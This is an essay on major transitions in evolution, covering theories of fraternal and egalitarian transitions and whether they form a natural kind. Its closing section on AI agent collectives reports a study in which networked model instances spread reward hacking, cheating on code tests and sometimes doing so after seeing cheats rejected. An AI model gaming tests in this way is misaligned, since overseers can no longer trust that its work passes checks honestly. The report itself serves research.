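| Mating pair | Unlike | Comes together | No | Monogamy, where it lasts | No |

Some of these features tend to occur together. Wherever some members are sterile, they help their own species or their close kin, which fits the view that kin selection produced sterility. Groups that stay together are usually inherited too, but these two features are almost the same fact, so finding them together is weak evidence for any theory.

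Other features do not always occur together. Like units may be unrelated, as in a supercolony. A group formed by separate units coming together may consist of kin, as most *Dictyostelium* fruiting bodies do. Squid and *V. fischeri* cooperate closely, although no squid inherits its bacteria. Most of these cases are in the table because they are hard to classify, so the table does not show how often the features occur separately in nature.

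Biologists and philosophers have proposed several other schemes. *Dictyostelium*, lichens and the squid with its bacteria are good tests of these schemes because each separates the features differently.

### Cooperation and conflict on separate scales

Queller himself, with Strassmann, proposed a scheme that classifies groups by how their members behave, regardless of how the groups formed. It rates cooperation and conflict separately. As Strassmann explains in *What is the meaning of 'one'?* (2009), a Rice University press release, "the opposite of high cooperation is not conflict. It's absence of cooperation". The two ratings define a plane with four regions.

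| | Less conflict | More conflict |
|---|---|---|
| More cooperation | Organisms: a honeybee colony; aphid and *Buchnera* | Societies: a human city; legume and rhizobia |
| Less cooperation | Simple groups: most aphid clones; cattle egret and buffalo | Competitors: lion and gazelle |

All three test cases are organisms on this plane. Queller and Strassmann rate a group's actual cooperation and conflict. They treat relatedness, mutual dependence and joint reproduction as possible explanations of the group's position, not as part of what makes it an organism. *Some theoretical insights into the hologenome theory of evolution* calls this indifference to inheritance the most interesting aspect of their approach. It is also an advantage over Queller's table, which includes kinship in the description of a fraternal transition, because biologists can use the plane to test whether groups of close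 relatives have less conflict.

Queller and Strassmann also distinguish two routes to becoming an organism. *Volvox* and the aphids that defend their clone started as simple groups and added cooperation, while honeybees, and figs with their wasps, started as societies and reduced conflict. These routes do not match the fraternal–egalitarian division, since the second includes both honeybees, which are fraternal, and figs and wasps, which are not. In these four examples, the clones took the first route and the non-clonal groups took the second, which agrees with Bourke's point that even a family has conflicts that a clone lacks.

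The plane's main weakness is that neither axis has a unit that applies to both a lichen and a city, so a group's position depends on judgement. Low conflict is also ambiguous, since the algae in a lichen may simply be unable to resist the fungus.

Díaz-Muñoz, Boddy and colleagues (2016), in *Contextual organismality*, object to giving each group a single point on the plane. Well-fed *Dictyostelium* amoebae compete for bacteria, while starving ones cooperate to build a stalk. Even a honeybee colony, one of the most cooperative groups in nature, changes position when it reproduces, because rival young queens fight to the death to head it. Díaz-Muñoz and colleagues propose studying what moves a group across the plane, such as hunger, crowding or stage of life.

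They also suggest that the most integrated organisms depend least on context, and that dependence on context may be a step towards integration. The first claim is partly circular, because a group that often fell into conflict would be rated less integrated anyway. The second is a prediction about history, and it would be wrong if the ancestors of tightly integrated organisms had been integrated in all conditions from the start.

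### Three measures of reproduction

An organism on Queller and Strassmann's plane need not reproduce as a unit. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, starts from reproduction instead, because nobody can talk about fitness or heritability without knowing which things are the parents of which. Godfrey-Smith scores groups of living parts on three measures:

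- **Bottleneck:** how far the group narrows between generations.
- **Germ-line specialisation:** how far reproduction is limited to certain parts.
- **Integration:** how much the parts depend on each other and work as a whole.

Humans score high on all three measures (bottleneck, reproductive specialisation and integration), and a herd of buffalo scores low on all of them. An oak starts from a single fertilised egg, but many of its branches can flower, so it scores higher on the bottleneck than on specialisation. Some sea anemones form mat-like colonies with separate reproducers and "warriors" that fight other colonies. Godfrey-Smith's *Philosophy of Biology* (2014) notes that these animals interact only with those nearby, so their colonies have some specialisation but little integration.

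*Dictyostelium* gets an intermediate score for specialisation because its stalk cells die but could have become spores. Its bottleneck score depends on where a generation begins. There is no bottleneck if it begins when about 10,000 amoebae enter a mound. But in the wild those amoebae have usually descended from one cell that landed in a patch of food, and counting from that cell gives the narrowest possible bottleneck.

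A lichen is well integrated but has no germ line that serves both partners. Each of its soredia contains a few algal cells and some hyphae, which is a moderate bottleneck for the pair, but its spores do not carry the alga. The squid and its bacteria are harder to score because the pair has no offspring, although the squid passes through a single-cell bottleneck and one bacterium usually founds the population in each crypt. This result is useful because it shows that the partnership lacks reproduction as a pair, even though its members work well together.

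The three scores mainly serve to classify cases, but the bottleneck can also be used to make a prediction. If each group starts from k founders drawn at random from a large population, on average 1/k of the heritable variation lies between groups. Selection among groups can therefore act on only a tenth of the variation when there are ten founders, but on all of it, apart from new mutations, when there is one. Ryan, in *Evolution of genetic bottleneck*, therefore expects that as bottlenecks evolve, the link between traits and fitness will weaken among the parts and strengthen among the groups. The experiments on *Dictyostelium* agree with this, since mixing the spores in every round allowed mutants that could not fruit on their own to spread.

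When the founders are unrelated, 1/k is also the average relatedness within a group. The bottleneck measure therefore overlaps with the kinship row in Queller's table and is not independent evidence.

### Bodies and lineages

Wilmsen and Kost distinguish two components that a living unit may have. A physiological component is a self-maintaining, integrated body. An evolutionary component is whatever allows the unit to vary, reproduce and pass on its differences. A mule has only a physiological component, whereas a virus has only an evolutionary one because it depends on a cell to reproduce it. Counting the components in single and compound units gives six types.

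| Type | Physiological component | Evolutionary component | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One | None | Mule; worker bee |
| II | None | One | Virus; plasmid |
| III | One | One | Free-living bacterium |
| IV | Several, independent | Several, independent | Squid and *V. fischeri* |
| V | One, shared | Several, independent | *Dictyostelium* slug |
| VI | One, shared | One, shared | Aphid and *Buchnera*; honeybee colony |

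Only Type VI is a completed transition. Wilmsen and Kost put lichens in Type VI when the fungus and alga reproduce together. The three test cases therefore fall into three different types, and this scheme separates them better than any other.

It also allows a unit to change type as it develops. *Dictyostelium* begins as single amoebae (Type III), which gather into a loose group (IV) and then form a slug (V). A Portuguese man-of-war starts as a single polyp and buds off others, which stay attached and specialise until none can live alone. The colony ends as Type VI. Queller's table does not represent such changes, though they are largely why *Dictyostelium* is hard to classify.

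Some of Wilmsen and Kost's assignments are open to doubt. They classify the *Dictyostelium* slug as Type V because unrelated amoebae can mix each time a group forms. But if most wild slugs are clones, the next slug usually has the same genotype as the last despite the mixing. The better reason to deny that *Dictyostelium* has completed a transition is that its amoebae can feed and divide alone.

Wilmsen and Kost suggest ways to test whether a partnership is in the right category. Biologists can remove a host's microbes, exchange them for those of another species, look for genes that one partner has lost and the other supplies, or trace labelled nutrients between the partners. These tests are less useful for judging the categories themselves, which Wilmsen and Kost call a heuristic tool. An ant queen, for instance, is Type III on her mating flight and Type II in the nest, and the right type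 can depend on the question a biologist is asking.

The scheme suggests a sequence, and some symbioses do move from a loose association (IV) to a shared physiology (V) and then to shared inheritance (VI). Other partnerships need not follow that order. Aphids reliably inherit *Regiella* but do well without it, and none of the six types combines joint inheritance with a host that doesn't need its partner. In the experiments that put bacteria into a fungus, the researchers selected for inheritance before the fungus needed the bacteria.

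### Closed groups

Boomsma's scheme is much stricter. As Bourke summarises it, a group is closed if no new genes can enter after its founding pair forms it, and open if they can. Open groups remain societies however cooperative they become, and never give rise to a major transition. A transition happens when the members of a closed group irreversibly become parts of a larger whole. Mitochondria do this by living inside the host cell and reproducing with it, cells by committing permanently to the body, and insects by developing into workers that cannot mate.

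The founding pair must also stay together for life. Boomsma sees the same lifetime commitment between host and organelle, between egg and sperm in a zygote, and between a queen and her only mate. In his account, egalitarian and fraternal transitions depend on a single condition, whereas Queller gives each its own way of controlling conflict.

None of the three test cases meets Boomsma's criterion. Other clones can enter a *Dictyostelium* mound, and the amoebae can live alone in the next generation. A lichen's fungus can produce spores that leave the alga behind, and most of the algae can live outside lichens. The squid expels most of its bacteria every dawn. Boomsma's scheme therefore excludes all three cases but doesn't distinguish among them, although a lichen fragment is plainly closer to an aphid with *Buchnera* than a hatching squid is.

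Boomsma's account predicts that no insect colony with workers set apart during development descends from an open society. This could easily have been wrong, but Bourke reports that evolutionary trees give it some support. An obligately multicellular lineage that descended from aggregating cells would be evidence against the wider theory, which is one reason the ancestry of magnetotactic bacteria matters.

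Bourke accepts much of this but doubts that groups had to be closed beforehand. In an early insect colony, a daughter might have mated with an outside male, stayed in the nest and replaced her mother. Keeping the ability to mate would have benefited her while colonies were small. Suppose a queen has a 40 per cent chance of dying early and her daughters are equally likely to succeed her. If she has four daughters, each has a 10 per cent chance of becoming queen, but if she has 400, the chance falls to 0.1 per cent and the ability to mate is hardly worth keeping.

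On this account, colonies became closed because workers lost the ability to mate, so closure was a result of the transition, not a precondition for it. Bourke points out that workers in bumblebees and vespine wasps (which include yellowjackets) still have the organ that stores sperm, and that few ant lineages have workers without ovaries. If whole cohorts of workers had become sterile at once, these organs might be expected to have disappeared early and in more lineages. But an organ can outlast its use, so this evidence does not show that workers ever used the sperm-storing organ to replace queens. Reconstructing the ancestors' mating habits would be a better test.

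Boomsma and Bourke also differ over what kept helping worthwhile. Boomsma's theory requires b to exceed c for many generations, and Bourke doubts that the environment would stay favourable that long. Bourke proposes instead that low conflict and large colonies reinforced each other, which also raised b. They agree that cells in a new clone had no grounds for conflict, though Bourke adds that earlier transitions had already brought selfish genes under control.

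### Coercion in large families

Birch raises a different objection to the kinship row in Queller's table. Large fraternal groups are highly redundant, meaning they have many more workers than a task requires. A blood donor, for example, can lose an eighth of the body's red blood cells without much harm. Redundancy is useful because spare specialists can replace lost ones, so no member has to remain able to do every job. But the more redundant the group, the less any one worker contributes, and the more she could gain by idling and laying her own eggs.

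Birch compares a worker's two options:

Working: B × p₁ − c

Idling: B × p₀

Here p₁ is the chance that the task succeeds if she works, p₀ is the chance if she does not, c is what she loses by working, and B is the benefit of success. B already includes the benefit to her relatives, weighted by relatedness, so kinship cannot be counted again to solve the problem.

Suppose B is worth 200 offspring to her, and her help raises the chance of success from 99.98 to 99.99 per cent. Working gains her 0.02 offspring, so if it also means having half an offspring fewer, she does much better to idle. Birch compares this to voting, since one vote almost never decides the result but still takes time to cast.

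Coercion can make a worker gain more by working than by staying idle. In some colonies, the queen and the workers eat about 98 per cent of the eggs that workers lay. This reduces the offspring an idle worker could have had from 0.5 to 0.01, which is less than the 0.02 she gains by working. Birch proposes that coercion evolved first, by kin selection, that it made extreme redundancy stable, and that redundancy then allowed extreme specialisation. If so, kinship still matters in large fraternal groups, partly because it favours coercion.

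Birch argues that workers police each other because they are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. In ants, bees and wasps, this is true on average only if the queen has mated with more than two males. If the queen mated once, a worker is related by 1/4 to her brothers and by 3/8 to a sister's sons, so relatedness alone gives her no reason to destroy her sisters' eggs, though the queen still has a reason to. Worker castes began in monogamous families, so worker policing based on relatedness probably came later. Birch's argument can be right about large colonies even if Boomsma is right about their origin.

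The account is less secure for bodies. Birch describes the extension to cells as speculative, and the puzzle arises only if surplus members add almost nothing. Spare red blood cells may be useless on most days but save an animal's life after a wound. The proposed order is still testable, because a lineage that evolved huge, highly specialised colonies without earlier coercion would count against it.

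### Groups that the environment supplies

*Individuality Through Ecology* presents ecological scaffolding, a theory that starts with a group's surroundings rather than with properties of its members, such as kinship and policing. Suppose cells live on separate patches and a few of them occasionally disperse to new ones. The cells on each patch form a distinct group, dispersal gives that group offspring, and the new group resembles the old one because its founders came from it. Groups can then evolve by natural selection before their members have any adaptation to group life.

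This can favour restraint. In a simple case, one cell founds each patch and cells disperse on day ten. A fast-growing strain exhausts its food by day five and is down to 10 cells by day ten, while a slow strain has 1,000. If every surviving cell has the same chance of founding a new patch, a patch of the slow strain leaves 100 times as many descendants, even though the fast strain would outcompete the slow one in any patch that contained both. Patches with many founders would usually contain both, so the scaffold works best when it includes a bottleneck.

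A transition needs a further step, endogenization, in which groups evolve ways to stay together without the scaffold. For example, cells might begin to secrete a matrix that binds them. Van Gestel and Tarnita similarly distinguish groups that begin with a change in the environment from those that begin with a mutation. The single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* forms clumps when a predator is present, whereas in yeast a mutation in one gene can stop daughter cells from separating. Van Gestel and Tarnita add that a group can evolve as a unit only if it recurs in the life cycle, so its appearance at one moment isn't enough to judge whether it can.

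In *Dictyostelium*, patchy growth in the soil provides much of the scaffold. In the squid, each crypt is a patch with one founder, and bacteria disperse from it daily. This scaffold makes groups of *V. fischeri* into units, but it does not make the squid and its bacteria a unit together. For lichens, *Individuality Through Ecology* suggests that the environment holds the partners together because neither can live alone where lichens grow. That may be true on bare rock, but it cannot be true everywhere, because some lichen fungi take up algae that already live nearby.

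Scaffolding is not a full classification, since it has no categories for finished groups. But it predicts that if an experimenter removes the patches, a group that still depends on them will fall apart or lose its cooperation within some number of generations, while a group that has completed endogenization will not. Scaffolding also explains where relatedness comes from, which Hamilton's rule takes as given, so the two theories are compatible.

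### What the two kinds have in common

Some accounts drop the distinction between like and unlike parts. Clarke (2014), in *Origins of evolutionary transitions*, describes every transition as a shift between two states. In State One, heritable differences in fitness exist only between separate units, such as free-living cells. In State Two, they exist only between groups of those units. The parts can belong to one species or several, and Clarke expects many real organisms to remain between the two states.

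A wild *Dictyostelium* fruiting body looks close to State Two, because a relatedness of 0.975 means only about 2.5 per cent of the genetic variation is within groups. But amoebae also compete while they feed alone, and the resulting differences in fitness do not belong to any group. Lichens that spread by fragments can pass on differences between pairs of partners, unlike squid and their bacteria.

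Clarke also argues that biologists have concentrated too much on what stops cheats. In some groups there may be no practical way to cheat, or the benefits may be so large that the group survives a lot of cheating. Such a group could have a blank entry for control of conflict and still be just as stable. Clarke's two states do not predict which populations will make the shift, but they do specify what a biologist would have to measure to find out whether a population has made it.

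In *Evolutionary Connectionism*, Richard Watson and colleagues focus more on how transitions happen. In their view, both kinds of transition change reproductive relationships, whether through joint inheritance or a narrower bottleneck. Either change reduces differences in fitness among the parts and can create heritable differences among the wholes. A soredium makes a lichen's partners reproduce together. The squid and its bacteria have no such mechanism, and in *Dictyostelium* the bottleneck narrows mostly because of patchy growth.

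They compare this process to learning in a neural network, where small adjustments to the connections between simple units can produce complex behaviour in the whole. They argue that selection adjusts the relationships between organisms in an equivalent way. The comparison is meant to explain how selection on the parts could create a group well suited to evolve as a unit, even before any selection acts on such groups. If the analogy holds, stronger reproductive links should tend to evolve between partners that repeatedly do well together.

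They recognise that evolution could instead lock partners into an arrangement that hinders later adaptation. Cicadas and *Hodgkinia* may be an example. Their reproductive link is as strong as any in the table, yet because of it some cicadas must now pass on many fragments of a bacterium that did the same work before it split.

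## Whether the major transitions form a natural kind

Clarke and Watson treat fraternal and egalitarian transitions as versions of one process. If they are right, what biologists learn about selfish workers in an ant colony may help to explain how early cells dealt with selfish mitochondria. Otherwise, the two transitions may have little in common beyond the label. In philosophical terms, the question is whether the transitions form a natural kind, a group whose members are similar regardless of how people classify them.

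### Two standards for a natural kind

Gold is a standard example of a natural kind. Every gold atom has 79 protons, no other atom does, and this number explains why gold is dense and does not rust. A chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample can expect every other pure sample to melt at the same temperature. Objects bought on a Tuesday also share a property, but it supports no predictions about them.

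An essence is a property that all members of a kind have, that nothing else has and that explains their other typical features. Gold's essence is its proton number. Species seem to lack essences, since a tiger born without stripes is still a tiger. The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed a looser standard, which *How to Relate Major Transitions in Life and Cognition?* (Saberi, 2025) applies to the major transitions. Under this standard, members of a kind need only have properties that tend to occur together, either because some make the others more likely or because an underlying mechanism maintains them all. The category must also be useful for explaining and generalising. Tigers qualify because common descent and interbreeding keep their typical features together, though no single feature is required.

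A clear definition alone satisfies neither standard. The category "animals that weigh more than a kilogram" is clearly defined, but a biologist who studies one member learns little about the others.

Whether the major transitions form a natural kind matters most for those that biologists cannot observe in progress. As far as anyone knows, the eukaryotic cell arose only once, whereas multicellularity arose many times and living algae show several degrees of it. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry hoped that understanding one transition would help biologists understand the others. Brett Calcott, whose argument Saberi adopts, compares the transitions to the wings of birds and bats, which evolved separately but are similar because they met the same physical demands. On this view, a finding about ants applies to cells only if both faced the same problem.

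### The charge of disunity

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry described the major transitions both as losses of independent reproduction and as changes in how organisms store and transmit information. The origin of multicellularity fits both descriptions, but the genetic code and human language are on the 1995 list only because they fit the second.

Queller joked in his review that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry had really written two books, which Szathmáry recalls him titling "The Acquisition of Inheritance Characteristics" and "Cooperators since Life Began". In 2011 Daniel McShea and Carl Simpson were harsher, complaining of theoretical inconsistency and writing that "enough is enough". In 2016 Maureen O'Malley and Russell Powell argued that both the original list and Szathmáry's revision include events that don't meet a common set of criteria and leave out others that do.

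Herron compared eight lists published between 1974 and 2021, including his own. The table gives the number that include each event.

| Origin of | Lists that include it |
|---|---|
| Eukaryotic cells | 8 |
| Multicellularity | 8 |
| Insect societies with sterile workers | 8 |
| Protocells or life | 7 |
| Chromosomes | 6 |
| Sex | 3 |
| Language | 3 |
| Plastids (such as the chloroplasts of plants) | 3 |
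| Mutualisms (such as lichens) | 3 |
| Genetic code | 2 |

The lists agree on three transitions and differ widely on the rest. This agreement is weaker evidence of a natural kind than it looks, because later authors had read the earlier ones. The three also include both of Queller's types, since the eukaryotic cell is egalitarian and the other two are fraternal. Removing language and the genetic code makes the list tidier but doesn't show that the two types belong to a single kind.

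O'Malley and Powell would give up the search for a single category and study the transitions as turning points with different causes and effects. McConwell, in *The Disunity of Major Transitions in Evolution*, also thinks disunity can be productive. McConwell compares cooperation among cells with the mutualism between figs and wasps, and argues that chance events such as mutations gave the transitions different causal mechanisms. On this view, biologists should recognise several kinds of transition, and no property or set of properties is shared by all transitions and only by them.

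That last claim, if true, rules out an essence but not a property cluster, which does not require a universal feature. McConwell's point about mechanisms is more damaging, because something must make the properties in a cluster occur together. But some of the diversity comes from the choice of cases. Figs and wasps do not reproduce as a pair, so a stricter definition would exclude them.

### Stricter definitions

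Michod restricted the list of major transitions to those that produce new units of selection, and called these evolutionary transitions in individuality. He defended this shorter list as a natural kind, which he defined as "a natural grouping of phenomena involving common problems and sharing common solutions".

Herron follows Michod but applies the criterion more strictly, counting as a major transition any evolutionary change that produces a new population of evolutionary individuals. This excludes the genetic code and language, along with proposed additions such as photosynthesis, nervous systems and the paired fins of fishes. It also includes some neglected cases. *Paulinella*, an amoeba that took in a photosynthetic bacterium fairly recently, qualifies for the same reason as the ancestors of plants. The most integrated colonial animals, such as the Portuguese man-of-war, also qualify.

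Herron rejects importance as a criterion, partly because biologists would have to wait to see whether a recent transition turned out to be important. Also, if a transition had to lead to a great diversity of species to count, nobody could study why some transitions do so and others do not.

Herron compares his proposal to the definition of a planet that astronomers adopted in 2006, which excluded Pluto. In his comparison, fraternal and egalitarian transitions are subtypes, like rocky planets and gas giants. Astronomers think that rocky planets generally form close to a star and gas giants further out, where water freezes. Both form from the disc of gas and dust around a young star, so one theory can explain why they differ. Herron needs to show that one theory can also explain why the two types of transition differ, but the comparison assumes this. The two types could instead be like jadeite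 and nephrite, the two minerals called jade. These look alike and are both tough enough to carve, but they have different compositions and crystal structures, and explaining how one forms does not explain how the other does.

Okasha (2022), in *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, defines a transition as the evolution of a higher-level unit from units that once lived freely. The evolution of multicellular organisms qualifies, but the evolution of livers does not, because livers evolved when parts of an existing body became different from one another, not when free-living cells joined. Okasha gives three reasons for this definition: it avoids the vague idea of a change in how information is transmitted, it offers the best hope of finding a natural kind, and it suits the search for a general theory. The last two are reasons to try the definition, so Okasha treats the claim that transitions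 form a natural kind with two sub-kinds as a working hypothesis.

Okasha's higher-level unit is an organism, while Herron's is an evolutionary individual. Herron thinks biologists can tolerate such differences because most definitions will pick out the same transitions. That is true of animals and eukaryotic cells, but less so of the hard cases. The squid and its luminous bacteria are an organism by Queller and Strassmann's standard, yet the pair does not produce offspring as a unit. Most such disagreements involve partners of different species, so the choice of definition affects the boundary of the egalitarian class more than that of the fraternal class.

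Szathmáry keeps both of the original descriptions and calls the combination "a feature rather than a bug". Anything that evolves by natural selection must multiply and pass on its variations, so a theory of transitions should explain changes in both multiplication and inheritance. His revised table pairs each new unit with a new way of handling information. Multicellular bodies, for example, needed a way for a dividing liver cell to produce more liver cells even though it carries the same genes as a skin cell. Szathmáry adds that nobody claimed that every transition had all the common features, a position close to Boyd's standard.

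It is hard to show that the two changes tend to occur together. A table of transitions cannot show this, just as a list of smokers with lung cancer cannot show that smoking causes it. Biologists would also need to know how often new kinds of inheritance evolve without new units, and vice versa. The term "information" is also so broad that some change in information accompanies almost any major event. Saberi points out that quite different evolutionary pressures shaped genetic and linguistic information.

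### An attempt to measure transitions

In *Operationalizing Major Evolutionary Transitions*, Carmel and Shavit (2019) looked for a common pattern by scoring living species on four features. Size is the number of cells in a body or animals in a colony. Indivisibility means the members cannot survive and complete their life cycle alone. Reproductive specialisation means some members have permanently lost the ability to reproduce. Nonreproductive specialisation means the nonreproductive members differ from one another, as nerve and muscle cells do.

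Researchers scored 19 cases in three groups: one family of green algae, other multicellular organisms, and animals that live in colonies. Within each group, each system had every feature found in the smaller ones. The researchers inferred four stages.

| Stage | Features present | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The four-celled alga *Tetrabaena*; halictine bees |
| 1 | Indivisibility | The alga *Pandorina*, with 8 to 16 cells |
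| 2 | Indivisibility, reproductive specialisation | *Volvox*; honeybees |
| 3 | All three | Mammals; ants and termites |

If the features always appeared in this order, they would form the kind of cluster that Boyd's standard requires. The multicellular magnetotactic bacteria fit stage 1, since their cells die outside the group but none are known to be sterile. Slime moulds fit less well, because Carmel and Shavit find none of the three features in a fruiting body of about a million cells. They exempt slime moulds from their general pattern on the ground that these are not strictly multicellular.

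The pattern may also be partly due to how they chose the cases. They aimed to include only species that differed in some feature from those already in the table, so the 19 cases are not a random sample. *The diversity of social complexity in termites*, a larger comparison within one group, found no significant association between sterility and other signs of complexity, such as colony size and the variety of worker forms. The features of a fraternal transition can therefore vary separately even among termites.

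Carmel and Shavit regard indivisibility as the turning point. They argue that once members cannot live alone, each one's fitness depends only on the group's, so members no longer gain by cheating. Cancer is a counterexample, since a tumour cell cannot live outside the body but can still outgrow its neighbours. Indivisibility also does not guarantee that the group reproduces. Carmel later applied a version of the scheme to human societies in *Human societal development*. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* replies that people can become dependent on each other without their societies becoming units that reproduce. Figs and fig wasps likewise depend on each other without forming a unit that reproduces.

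All 19 cases are fraternal, which is the most serious gap for a general theory. Aphids and *Buchnera* do different jobs and cannot live apart, yet both still reproduce. They have indivisibility and a form of nonreproductive specialisation without reproductive specialisation, a combination that none of the four stages allows. Carmel and Shavit argue that specialisation in other tasks could not come before specialisation in reproduction, because it would affect how fast cells grow and divide. In an egalitarian union, specialisation in other tasks does come first, because the partners were already different when they met, and sterility never follows. The proposed sequence might hold for fraternal transitions, but it cannot describe both types.

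### Whether both types have a common explanation

Herron suggests three principles that might apply to every transition. Cooperation among the parts plays an important role, division of labour often follows, and groups with more parts tend to be more complex in other ways. The principle about size rests on Carmel and Shavit's fraternal cases. Cooperation is hard to separate from the idea of an integrated whole. Division of labour occurs in both fraternal and egalitarian transitions, but for different reasons. Cells in a clone start alike and become different, while the partners in a symbiosis already differ when they join, so a theory of how cells specialise would not explain why *Buchnera* makes amino acids.

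Okasha lists some principles that are more abstract: the parts must gain something from joining, selfish parts can destabilise the group, and selection between groups must eventually outweigh selection within them. These probably apply to all transitions, though Okasha warns that they may be too general to answer the questions biologists ask about any particular transition. For instance, they don't explain how the first protocells acquired membranes.

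The principle about selection within and between groups is nevertheless more than a truism. Suppose a selfish *Buchnera* mutant increases its share of the bacteria in each egg by 10 per cent but reduces the aphid's number of offspring by 5 per cent. It leaves 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045 times as many copies as a normal bacterium, so it spreads for as long as eggs contain both kinds. If each egg received only one bacterium, the mutant would soon have no normal neighbours to outcompete, and only the 5 per cent loss would remain. Queller used the same argument for mutant cells in an animal body.

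A finding about bottlenecks in animals also applies to the bacteria in an aphid, because those bacteria are related units of the same kind, a fraternal group inside an egalitarian alliance. It does not apply to the relationship between the bacteria and the aphid. Whether other findings apply also depends on why they hold.

| Finding | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|
| Sterility can spread if it helps relatives enough (fraternal) | Not between species, where relatedness is zero |
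| Groups with fewer founders differ more from each other (fraternal) | Yes, if hosts draw their microbes from a common pool |
| Inherited symbionts decay when they cannot exchange DNA (egalitarian) | Only to other lineages without exchange, which excludes most animals |
| Larger groups have more specialised members (fraternal) | Unknown, since nobody has tested it on egalitarian unions |

The major transitions therefore share an explanation in terms of selection within and between groups, but they differ in what aligns the parts' interests. By Boyd's standard they are at best a loose kind. A biologist who knows only that an event was a major transition can predict that something limits conflict among the parts, but not whether it is kinship, joint inheritance or fair meiosis.

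Herron's criterion identifies transitions by their result, a new population of individuals. It does not supply an essence either, because an essence would explain a kind's other properties, as gold's proton number does. Griesemer and Shavit (2023), in *Scaffolding individuality*, raise the related worry that a theory may be circular if it explains the transition by individuality, inheritance and units of selection at the higher level, since all three are products of the transition. They propose starting from the interactions among the members of a community before it becomes an individual.

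### Units of selection that are not individuals

Herron treats "evolutionary individual" and "unit of selection" as the same thing, but Prieto denies that they are. In his account, an individual has parts that hold together within a boundary, remains the same thing over time and exists in its own right. Natural selection requires only variation, differences in fitness and inheritance, and Prieto argues that a loose collection can have all three but little individuality. He cites Sébastien Ibanez, who argues that even ecosystems can evolve by natural selection although they are not individuals in the usual sense.

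Herron could answer by dropping the word "individual" and defining a transition as the origin of a new population of units of selection, but this definition would be too broad. In ecological scaffolding, the environment divides cells among separate patches, and selection acts on the patches. The patches would therefore count as a new population of units, even though every cell on them can still live and reproduce alone. Herron accepts that individuality comes in degrees and would probably call the patches an intermediate case, but then many ordinary instances of selection between groups would be intermediate cases too.

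Prieto's argument therefore shows that Herron's criterion is incomplete rather than mistaken. Adding Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's condition, that the parts can no longer reproduce outside the whole, excludes the patches but keeps animals and eukaryotic cells. Herron calls this condition the most important feature of the original theory but leaves it out of his definition.

Prieto also describes a transition in more detail, as a transfer of roles. At the start, the parts reproduce, face selection as units and accumulate adaptations, while the group at most faces selection. By the end, the group does all three. Prieto works through this sequence only for a fraternal transition. He allows that the parts may keep reproducing, as they would have to in an egalitarian transition, so their continued reproduction cannot show that a transition is unfinished.

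### Whether the subtypes are better kinds

Fraternal transitions come closer to forming a natural kind than the major transitions as a whole do. They have happened many times, and one mechanism, kinship, explains why sterile members and low conflict tend to occur together. This explanation also makes predictions that could have failed, such as that obligate multicellularity evolves only in clonal groups.

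The hard cases show that relatedness is a better test of membership in the kind than fungibility, the "like units" row of Queller's table. Unrelated ant queens that share a nest are alike but still come into conflict, whereas *Dictyostelium* has kept its sterile stalk even though its cells aggregate, because most wild groups are clones. Argentine ants are a weaker counterexample than they seem, because a kind defined by a cluster of properties can have exceptions if something explains them, and these ants inherited their sterile workers from ancestors that lived in families.

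Even within this kind, findings about ants may not apply to cells. The effect of relatedness on altruism does apply, since Hamilton's rule covers both. But worker policing is harder to extend to cells, because Birch explains it by differences in relatedness that don't exist within a clone.

The egalitarian class is a weaker kind, because its members mainly share a lack of kinship and sterility. Genes on a chromosome stay together because they are copied together, and mitochondria stay with their hosts because they live inside a cell that divides, but the partners in a lichen stay together in only some of their offspring. Some lists also include sex, in which the partners separate in every generation.

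A narrower group, in which one cell comes to live permanently inside another, has more in common. It includes mitochondria, plastids, the *Paulinella* symbiont and *Buchnera*. Their hosts pass them on, and they have lost many genes needed for independent life and can no longer live alone. Plastids are especially useful to compare, because several lineages acquired theirs by taking in an alga that already had them. Herron expects these later unions to shed light on the origin of the first chloroplasts. Such comparisons have limits, since mitochondria have escaped much of the decay that affects insect symbionts. But biologists can look for the cause of that difference by comparing otherwise similar cases.

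Queller's two types may not cover every transition. Paul Rainey has proposed another, "autogenic transitions in individuality", in which an entity that arises inside an individual becomes part of a new one. *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, lists transmissible cancers among the examples Rainey uses to explore the idea. These tumours begin as cells of an animal's own body and spread to other animals as a separate lineage. If such a lineage ever merged with its hosts, the partners would have started as clones, as in a fraternal transition, but joined as unlike and mostly unrelated units, as in an egalitarian one.

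## Collectives of AI agents

Szathmáry, who helped found the theory of major transitions, warns that AI systems could soon evolve by natural selection. Rainey thinks humans and AI could merge into a new kind of individual. Both claims depend on what AI systems copy and pass on, and so does whether "clonal" and "aggregative" are useful labels for groups of AI agents.

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that plans and carries out tasks with little human direction. The model's weights are a large set of numbers that hold what it learned in training. A company can store the weights in a file and run many copies of the model from it at once. Each running copy is called an instance.

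### Alike in weights, unlike in goals

Many instances of one model may work on the same task. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, connected up to 256 instances in a network. A team may also combine different models. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, quotes Eric Drexler on systems that start dozens of specialised models on demand for short tasks. Instances of one model may also have different instructions or serve different users. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, note that agents in strategic interactions already often run on the same model, partly because users choose from the same few leading ones. If a buyer and a seller both send agents to negotiate, the agents may have identical weights but opposite instructions.

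Queller's table describes the units of a fraternal group as like and fungible. Shared genes give the cells of a clone the same abilities. They also give the cells the same interests, because selection favours whatever spreads those genes. The buyer's agent and the seller's agent have the same abilities, and they are fungible because each could do the other's job if someone swapped their instructions. But their interests are opposed, since one gains what the other loses.

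Different instructions can bring instances into conflict even within a team. In one of Vaid's experiments, the same model both wrote and reviewed code. The reviewer approved only one of 172 submissions that cheated on a test. Of the 172 workers that then saw the cheat, nearly always labelled "rejected", 59 cheated anyway.

"Clonal" and "aggregative" fit these groups awkwardly. All instances of a model come from one file, as the cells of a clone come from one founder. But a person or a program starts each instance separately and places it in the group, whereas the cells of a clonal group divide and stay together. Wild *Dictyostelium* fruiting bodies are similar, because they form by aggregation but their cells are usually clones of one another. Aggregation matters in the slime mould because cells from other clones can join. Similarly, a group of agents can be joined by an outsider that has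 identical weights but works for someone else.

### Relatedness among agents

Relatedness could replace these labels with a number. For agents, it would measure how much more often members of a group match than agents picked at random from the whole population:

r = (Q − q)/(1 − q)

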